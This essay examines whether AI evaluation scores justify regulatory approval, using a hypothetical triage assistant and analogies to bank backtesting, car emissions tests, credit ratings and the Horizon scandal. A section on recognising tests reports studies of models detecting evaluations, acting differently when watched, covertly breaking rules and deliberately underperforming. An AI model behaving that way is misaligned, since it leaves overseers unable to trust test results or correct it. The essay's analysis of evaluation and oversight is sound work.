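Over 250 trading days, the supervisor counts "exceptions", the days on which the loss was larger than the model's figure. An accurate model covers the loss on 99% of days, so it should have about 2.5 exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance of rejecting an accurate model and of accepting an inaccurate one for different cut-offs.

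| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | Models covering 98% of days accepted | Models covering 97% of days accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No single cut-off keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the committee used two. Up to 4 exceptions put a bank in the green zone, 5 to 9 in the amber zone (yellow in the 1996 text) and 10 or more in the red zone. The amber zone is for results that could have come from either a good model or a bad one.

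The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the multiplier for a bank's capital requirement at 1.50 in the green zone, raises it from 1.70 to 1.92 through the amber zone and sets it at 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank cannot reduce its number of exceptions by losing records.

Supervisors consider more than the number of exceptions. The bank must document and explain every exception, and the supervisor may discuss with it whether the model is at fault. A second test compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model calculates with those from the bank's own pricing systems. It can reveal that the model omits something important even in a year with few exceptions.

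The Basel Committee acknowledged in its 1996 document that the count has limited power to tell good models from bad ones. It also assumed that each day's result is independent of the others, although losses tend to cluster in a crisis, much as errors do across versions of one triage scenario. The Committee nevertheless preferred a clear but imperfect rule to pure judgement.

An AI regulator could copy the amber zone quite easily. A triage assistant with between 5 and 9 unsafe answers has a score below 1%, but the test hasn't shown that its true rate is below 1%. The regulator could order more test cases, or allow a limited launch in which nurses read every conversation, provided it fixed the rules for the second stage in advance.

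Copying Basel's boundaries would be a mistake, however. Its method starts by assuming that the model is accurate. Applied to 1,000 triage cases with a 1% limit, it would keep an assistant with 14 unsafe answers in the green zone and move it to the red zone only at 24. Bank supervisors can accept this leniency because they repeat the count every quarter, can check the model against market results, and require the bank to hold capital to absorb losses. Patients have no comparable protection, and unless someone follows up on what happened to them, the regulator may never learn about the unsafe answers.

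## Does tested behaviour carry over to use?

A regulator that never follows up on patients has to assume that the triage assistant treats the public as it treated the test cases. European regulators similarly assumed that cars would perform on the road as they did in tests, and more than twenty years of data show how wrong that was.

### From the laboratory to the road

Before a new car model goes on sale in the European Union, it runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the carbon dioxide (CO2) it emits. The EU's emission targets for carmakers apply to these laboratory figures. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and that cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

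In 2017 the EU began to replace the test with one that is closer to ordinary driving. The gap then shrank to about 8%, according to fuel records that drivers entered on a German website, but it has since grown. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and data from about 8 million cars put the gap for combustion engines at 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. The drivers' records show a smaller gap for those years, 11% to 12%, but it also rose.

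The gap between test results and actual emissions is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on electricity or fuel. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumed that people would drive on electricity far more than they did. Measuring the car more precisely would not have corrected that assumption.

Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions from new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the road figure by 1%. Someone who saw only the laboratory results would have thought combustion engines were getting steadily cleaner.

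### Volkswagen's software and the checks that followed

A gap like this can arise without fraud, since a manufacturer can legally design a car to do well at the speeds and temperatures in the test. Volkswagen's engineers went further and wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. On the road, some of the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later announced the violation in September 2015.

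In 2017 the EU added a road test for nitrogen oxides. It first allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, then lowered this to 1.43 times. The European Commission says national authorities must verify official CO2 values by testing cars already in service. According to the European Environment Agency, the Commission must also use data from fuel meters in cars to check that laboratory values stay representative.

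An AI regulator can copy the basic method of measuring the same property again outside the laboratory, but taking the measurement is harder. A cheap device can record fuel use on every journey, while a person has to judge each piece of medical advice, and often nobody learns what happened to the patient.

Test detection may also arise differently in AI. Someone had to write Volkswagen's software, and investigators could look for it in the car's code. Gasser and colleagues point out that a model can adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to. But a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so they go too far in suggesting that models generally adapt while an evaluation is still running. Most of the adaptation happens afterwards, when the developer trains the next version.

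A sound test score may not predict how an AI system will behave in use, for four reasons. The developer may have trained the model on the test or tuned it to do well on it. The model may detect the test and behave differently. The deployed system may have different tools, users or safeguards from the tested one. The model may also have changed since it was approved. A check that reveals one of these problems can easily miss the others.

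### Training on the test

Suppose the regulator's 1,000 triage cases are public, and 600 of them were in the assistant's training data. The assistant answers all 600 safely and makes 4 mistakes on the other 400. Its error rate on the full test is 0.4%, but its error rate on unfamiliar cases is 1%, which is higher than the statute allows.

Benchmark questions and answers can get into training data by accident, because developers collect text from websites that also carry them. Gasser and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks. They also cite similar findings about Meta's Llama 2.

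To detect copying, the regulator can ask the same doctors to write new cases by the same procedure after training has ended. In this example, 1,000 new cases should produce about 10 unsafe answers instead of 4. A difference would not prove copying, because small changes in how people collect cases can also lower scores, as happened with ImageNet.

A developer that has never seen the test can still tune its assistant to it by training on thousands of tidy messages in the style doctors use. The assistant would then also do well on new cases of the same kind, and only differently written ones, such as real patients' messages, would show the weakness.

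Secret cases that the regulator regularly replaces are the obvious remedy for copying. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why replacement is necessary. They write a system's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, such as the advantage from leaked questions, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which in their model depends on how well its questions tell the best systems apart. It falls as questions leak or become too easy, and the noise in the score then grows.

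In this model, the most informative questions are about as hard as the best AI systems can answer. Few experts can write them, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises at an increasing rate as AI systems improve. They recommend a protected pool of questions with public procedures and independent governance. Their data on expert pay come from a single platform, micro1, so they are limited evidence of costs elsewhere.

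Leaked questions make a test less useful for both licensing and ranking models, but easy questions are a smaller problem for licensing. Although a question that every model gets right does not help a buyer choose between them, a regulator still wants to know that an assistant can recognise an ordinary heart attack.

Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Outside engineers cannot check the questions for errors, as they can with a public benchmark. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, each test sends the questions to the developer, so the regulator may have to retire them after one use.

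### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness raises two easily confused questions, whether a model can distinguish a test from real use and whether it then behaves differently.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied the first in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while the human comparison score was 0.92. These scores measure how well a model can identify tests when asked, and do not show that it would notice a test unprompted or that noticing would change its answers.

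OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied the second question in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

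The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that unawareness made them more common, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. The evaluations were also designed to provoke misconduct, so the percentages are not estimates of how often o3 misbehaved with ordinary users.

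Developers have reported similar problems in their system cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when its awareness of tests was suppressed, and its outputs included comments about being tested in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had seen high levels of such comments in preliminary testing. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

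Counts of these remarks are only a rough measure. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model that writes such a remark may not behave any differently. A fall in the count could mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model still recognises them but no longer mentions it.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence tests still provide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the tested settings. But he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to serve some long-term goal. The two views are compatible, because evidence can be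 strong enough to reject one worrying explanation but too weak to predict behaviour in general.

A regulator could check whether the triage assistant behaves differently in use by having doctors grade test conversations and real ones about similar complaints, without telling them which were which. If the assistant gave much worse advice in the real conversations, the regulator would know that the score had not carried over, but it would still have to find out whether this was because the assistant had recognised the tests.

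More realistic tests should reduce the problem. The regulator could base them on past conversations, with patients' details removed, and connect the assistant to the tools it uses in practice. Realism costs money, and it can conflict with privacy and safety. Patients may not want strangers to read about their symptoms, and an assistant that can call a real ambulance may send one to an invented patient. A simulated ambulance service is safer, but it also gives the model another way to detect that the situation is artificial.

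### The same model in a different system

Even a model that behaves identically in tests and in use can produce worse results when different people use it. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that did not use them. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

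The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting patients to supply details they have left out. A score on complete, written cases would not show whether they are. The regulator would need a trial with members of the public, much as the EU had to find out how people actually drove plug-in hybrids.

Differences in tools and safeguards are easier to find. The regulator can record the version, instructions, tools, filters and languages used in the test, and compare them with those in the product the company sells. If the company has added web search, for example, the regulator can rerun the cases with that one change. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to several systems working together, so checking each part separately may not be enough.

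Sometimes the people who know that a system's use differs from its test are not the people responsible for the test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes developers who do not know how others use their models unless those others monitor the use and report back. A change of use can also change a system's legal category. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for an ordinary use and then repurposed for a high-risk one.

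### When is a changed model a new model?

A company can update an online assistant without its users noticing. A version record or a digital fingerprint of the weights would show that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered. For example, saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the fingerprint.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose measuring the change in behaviour. One method tests the original and modified models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

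d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level on ability i, and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's level. If an update raises one ability by 2 levels and lowers another by 1, the distance is 3.

The other method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. In its simplest form,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose the triage assistant can choose between hospital, a doctor and home, and two versions each make the right choice in 90% of cases. Independent versions would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ½, or 81.5%, of cases. If the two versions agree in 95%, κ is about 0.73, so they are less alike than the 95% suggests.

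Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for general-purpose models because it captures broad changes and depends less on the choice of benchmark. The second seems better for the triage licence, because two versions could have the same general abilities and each give 4 unsafe answers in 1,000, but to completely different patients. A nurse who had learned to watch for the earlier version's mistakes would then miss those of the later version.

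Both methods need a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers. The regulator should also compare each update with the approved version, not just with the previous one. If the threshold on the first measure were 1, ten updates that each raised the same ability by 0.3 would all pass when compared only with the previous version, but the last would differ from the approved version by 3.

Full testing after every change is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper proxies, such as how much computation or data the modification used. They say researchers would first have to establish by experiment how well these predict changes in behaviour. The Commission already uses a proxy for the related question of when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its legal provider. The main indicator in the July 2025 guidance, discussed in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*,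 is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. That rule is easy to apply, but a small amount of further training can still change how a model behaves in the cases that matter to a regulator.

### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed from the start do not require one, even if the system continues to learn in use.

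Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers can take much advantage of this for complex models. They know of no technique that can set reliable limits in advance on how further training will change behaviour, and do not expect one soon.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids some of this difficulty by approving a procedure for making changes. A manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA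 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A plan for the triage assistant might allow the company to retrain it on newly common ways of describing symptoms, provided the new version gave no more than 4 unsafe answers in 1,000 fresh cases. Adding advice for children would need a new application. The company would have to test each retrained version and withhold any that failed, but it would not have to predict exactly how retraining would change the assistant. Such a plan is more flexible than the European Medicines Agency's approval of one locked version of AIM-NASH.

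Testing each update uses up fresh cases, so the plan has to limit how often the company can retake the test. A plan also cannot cover a change in the world, such as a new disease, that makes an unchanged assistant less safe. An expiry date helps because it forces a new test even if the company has changed nothing.

### When operating records count as evidence

Monitoring after release can reveal all four problems, but monitoring records are not automatically a test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using self-driving cars. Companies testing such cars in California had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", occasions when the automated system stops driving, for example because a person takes over. Ranking companies by disengagements per mile could mislead because they chose their own routes and testing strategies, so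 a cautious company on difficult streets could look worse than a careless one on an empty road.

Federal crash reports do not include the miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. Complaint counts for chatbots can mislead in a similar way if they leave out how much each chatbot is used. Suppose one triage assistant receives 12 complaints in 20,000 conversations and another receives 30 in 100,000. The first has fewer complaints but twice the complaint rate. Even comparing the rates assumes that both companies make it equally easy to complain, and that complaints are a fair guide to unsafe advice.

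Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which sets out in advance what would make operating records good enough to support a particular claim. The evaluator starts with the claim, and then has to:

- define the property and show that the recorded events represent it;
- state how many opportunities there were for those events to happen;
- specify the users, places and conditions that the claim covers;
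- document how someone detects, classifies and records each event;
- disclose who controls the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the analysis is.

A study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver compared their crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers. This is much more informative than a count of crashes, but it still depends on matching the roads and conditions. Waymo was involved in the study, so independent replication is desirable. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate can take hundreds of millions of miles.

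Lin and colleagues designed the contract for comparing systems, and nobody has yet tried it out as a procedure. Most of it also suits a fixed limit like the one in the triage statute. Each month, the regulator could draw a random sample of real conversations, have doctors grade them by the same rule as in the test, and follow up some patients to learn what their symptoms turned out to be. This would provide evidence about the 1% limit that complaints cannot.

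The company would have to arrange this before release. A triage company that kept only complaints would be unable to work out its error rates, as South Wales Police was after deleting the data it needed. Monitoring on this scale also needs money, trained staff and access to private medical conversations. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about all of these, and about competitive pressure to release products faster than people can monitor them.

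Operating records are much less useful in the voice-comparison case. The police seldom learn for certain who made a call, and a conviction does little to confirm the program's match if the jury relied on that match. A court would do better to ask for a new validation study that uses real telephone recordings of speakers whose identities are known.

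## Who approves the test, who runs it and who can challenge it?

A court that asks for a new validation study of the voice-comparison program needs someone to run it. The program's maker has the staff and equipment, but it also has an interest in a favourable result because it sells the program. The defence has good reason to be thorough but usually has little money. Other fields have dealt with this problem by building institutions that can make a test result acceptable even to people who distrust the party presenting it.

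### How a reading gets its authority

When a laboratory measures alcohol in drivers' blood, it uses a method approved by a government agency or standards body. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, then checks that the laboratory can carry out the method, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory must be impartial, employ competent people, validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty in its measurements and trace them to recognised standards. Accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory accredited for blood alcohol cannot claim to be accredited for DNA.

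Laboratories also compare their results. An organiser sends each of them a sample of the same blood and calculates

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory beyond 3 in either direction has to find out what went wrong.

Several laboratories could do the same with one locked version of the triage assistant and the same 1,000 cases. If the accepted count were 4 unsafe answers and σ were 1.5, a laboratory that counted 10 would have a z of 4 and would need to check its graders and harness. The accepted value would be harder to establish than in the blood comparison. There, the organiser knows how much alcohol it added, but the organiser of a triage comparison would have to rely on a panel of doctors or on the laboratories' average. If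 it used the average and all the laboratories made the same mistake, they would all pass.

Someone also has to be able to withdraw approval. An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory. Under the AI Act, national authorities can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and a notified body can withdraw a certificate it has issued. Certificates for the listed sensitive uses last at most four years, after which the system needs reassessment. Withdrawing approval is unpleasant because it casts doubt on past results as well as future ones, as New Jersey found with its badly calibrated breath analysers.

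### What exists for AI tests in late 2026

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces at a distance, and follows the AI Act's Annex VII procedure. Until BSI becomes a notified body, its assessment can help a company prepare for certification but cannot replace it. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German inspection company, for the same kinds of system in March, but DEKRA had not announced designation as a notified body either.

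BSI's other schemes are voluntary. In one, it tests a finished chatbot, including its prompts and safeguards, for qualities such as correct answers and toxicity. In another, it assesses how a company manages the risks of an AI product, and companies that pass receive a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. The maker of the triage assistant could buy both. The chatbot test would be useful evidence because it covers the product that patients use, but it would not create a presumption of compliance. Patients who saw the Mark of Trust might not realise that it covers the company's risk management, not the assistant's error rate.

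The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been working on who should be allowed to evaluate them. It proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed the proposal in July with experts from 19 organisations. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Read strictly, that would rule out anyone paid by the developer. Whether such evaluators qualify therefore depends largely on how the AI Office scores financial independence, and participants suggested changes on this point. The office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

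In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise in November on what counts as an adequate AI audit and whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators inside the company. Registering evaluators before deciding what an adequate audit is seems a little odd, though the state can at least use the registry to see who is doing the work.

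The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could become the venue for comparisons between laboratories. Nine countries and the European Union set it up in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members have tested some models jointly, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. The network shares methods but has no power to approve a test or accredit a laboratory.

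A regulator can find evaluators, certificates and guidance, but would struggle to find an approved test of "unsafe advice" that several accredited laboratories run and whose results they regularly compare.

### Evaluators who want to be let back in

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, decide what the evaluators can see and often pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful about what they say if they hope to get access and contracts again.

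Public disclosures give some idea of the time pressure on outside evaluators. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. It states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model in five business days. It reduced the scope of its work and then got four days, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed the short timelines on the companies' bargaining power.

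Evaluators can have financial and other ties to AI companies. METR does not take payment from these companies, but it disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because they give it free computing and access to unreleased models. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators Anthropic agreed to embed in September 2026, has a business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. Neither firm's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

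This is good evidence that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but weak evidence that they have been. METR published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and said it did not trust any of them. An evaluator that was mainly trying to please OpenAI would not have done that. Some ties are also hard to avoid, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths.

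### Who should choose and pay

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 asking AI companies to use several evaluators, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they publish. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their work.

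Pooled payment would help, but a developer that still chose its evaluator could just as easily deny a strict one its next contract. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a more complete reform can make audits more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories then polluted less.

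The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pool contributed. Measuring the smoke from a chimney a second time is also easier than repeating an evaluation that took a specialist team three weeks. Still, the experiment is probably the best available evidence that how auditors get their work affects what they report, and a regulator could copy most of it. For the triage test, the regulator could assign the laboratory itself, charge every applicant the same fee and send a tenth of the transcripts to a second laboratory.

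Legal requirements would give evaluators the greater bargaining power that Kokotajlo wants them to have, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Independent tests can also be invalid. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, whoever runs them.

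### When credit ratings had the force of law

Siegel-Singh compares AI auditing with bond rating, where sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The comparison is useful because US law also increased the importance of those ratings.

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, federal supervisors restricted banks' purchases of bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies it recognised, and other regulators later used ratings in similar ways. By then the agencies had begun to charge the sellers of bonds instead of the investors. A seller now needed a good rating to reach many regulated buyers, and could switch to another agency if one was too strict.

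According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest were one cause. Another was that the rating agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Buyers who faced lower capital requirements for highly rated bonds also had less reason to ask whether the ratings were right.

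Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute their own standards. National banks must now judge for themselves whether a borrower has "adequate capacity" to repay, though they may still look at ratings. Bank capital rules use a formula for many securities backed by pools of loans, and a risk classification from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for foreign governments' debt. Money-market fund managers must decide whether an investment carries minimal credit risk.

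The rating agencies remained influential after the references were removed. The three largest still issue about 95% of the ratings that agencies report to the SEC, and many private contracts still depend on ratings.

A replacement can also be worse than the rating. State insurance regulators, whom the federal order did not bind, had already stopped using ratings for mortgage securities in 2009 and hired an investment firm, PIMCO, to estimate the losses. Because the regulators chose the firm, this dealt with the old conflict of interest. But *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that the new rule also removed the capital that insurers had held against unexpected losses on those securities. Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded securities.

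The Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to some bonds, which is close to what reformers now propose for AI evaluators. The final Act told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. The history of credit ratings is a good argument against letting a company shop for a score that has legal force, but it can't show how well assignment would have worked. It also suggests that a regulator should keep the power to reject a score it no longer trusts, because ratings kept their legal force while the evidence against them grew.

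### Horizon

Many of the investors who relied on bad ratings could have afforded their own analysts, but the people who ran Britain's post office branches were much less able to challenge the computer output used against them.

Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice* (2025). The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024.

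The law of evidence made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since the repeal, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant produces such evidence, the party relying on the computer must prove that it was working correctly.

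A subpostmaster would have difficulty getting the evidence, which Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on the screen, but the error logs belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

A challenge was also expensive. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, represented himself in 2007 when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost, and the order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him. The 555 people who later won in the High Court settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

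The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* argues that the presumption was not the main cause. It blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is partly right, because Section 69 might not have saved every defendant. A dishonest prosecutor could have produced a witness to say the computer was working properly. But under the presumption, the Post Office usually didn't have to say anything about Horizon's reliability. The ministry accepts that a change could help defendants examine computer evidence and put more responsibility on the party that offers it.

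The presumption that a computer was working correctly is an even worse fit for a neural network. The computer running a voice-comparison program can multiply every weight correctly and still match the wrong man, because the weights are a poor guide to voices on a bad telephone line. The presumption would then be true but almost irrelevant, because a court would still need an error rate, which the presumption does not supply.

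### The unfinished reform

The ministry called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested that reform should cover evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI, and exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and "breathalyser readouts". Breathalyser readouts fit poorly in the second group, because a breath analyser calculates its reading, and New Jersey's analysers miscalculated some. A better reason to exclude them is that breath analysers already have their own system of approval and calibration. In September 2026, the ministry's web page still listed the consultation as a closed call for evidence.

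Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. A court could have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister intended to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), he also quoted a letter in which the minister said that German systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output.

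New procedure rules may not be enough. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) recorded its view that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law. If the same reasoning applies, new rules could require earlier notice and fuller disclosure but would leave the presumption in place. Criminal rules would also not help someone in Castleton's position, because his case was civil. Peers asked in the March debate whether the civil rules would change too.

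### What a challenger needs

Suppose the defendant in the voice-comparison case says the program is wrong. His lawyer first needs data on the program's errors under conditions like those of the threatening call, with missed matches and false matches counted separately. Without this data, she can only tell the jury that machines make mistakes in general.

She also needs the results for each pair of recordings. Suppose the program made 5 false matches in 500 comparisons of different speakers, or 1%. If 4 of the 5 came from the 40 pairs in which both men had the same regional accent, the rate for those pairs was 10%. If the caller had the same accent as the defendant, the 10% rate is the relevant one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes a format that records the original question separately from the exact input the model received, along with the model's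 settings, so an outsider can see whether the test conditions caused a mistake.

With access to the program, the defence can run its own test, which need not be large. If the program wrongly matched different speakers 5% of the time on noisy lines, 59 independent comparisons would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one false match, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. This takes much less work than reading source code, which the court in *Pickett* allowed for DNA software, and source code would reveal little about a neural network.

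Challenging a test requires an expert, who must be paid. Probable Futures, an academic project that answered the ministry's call for evidence, warned that reform will be ineffective unless the people it affects have adequate resources. Courts could reduce the expense by holding one well-funded challenge to each version of a program and making the results available in later cases, roughly as New Jersey's judges did for the Alcotest. But a poor defence in the first case could harm all later defendants, so they would still need a way to reopen the question.

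Patients who distrust the triage assistant have fewer ways to challenge it. The AI Act lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises the market, but most companies selling high-risk systems assess their own products. A patient may therefore have no decision by an outside body to appeal, and may never see the test.

### Secret questions

A challenger wants to see the test cases, but a regulator has good reason to hide them from the developer, who could train a model on them. Breath testing largely avoids this conflict because publishing the recipe for the calibration solution doesn't make the next machine any better at detecting it.

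The amount of damage depends on how many cases leak. If the developer trains on a share λ of them, the assistant handles all of those safely, and it learns nothing else from them, then a true error rate of p will on average appear as

(1 − λ)p

A true rate of 1% would appear as 0.9% if 100 of the 1,000 triage cases leak, and as 0.4% if 600 do. A regulator could probably accept the smaller distortion, or leave the published cases out of the score.

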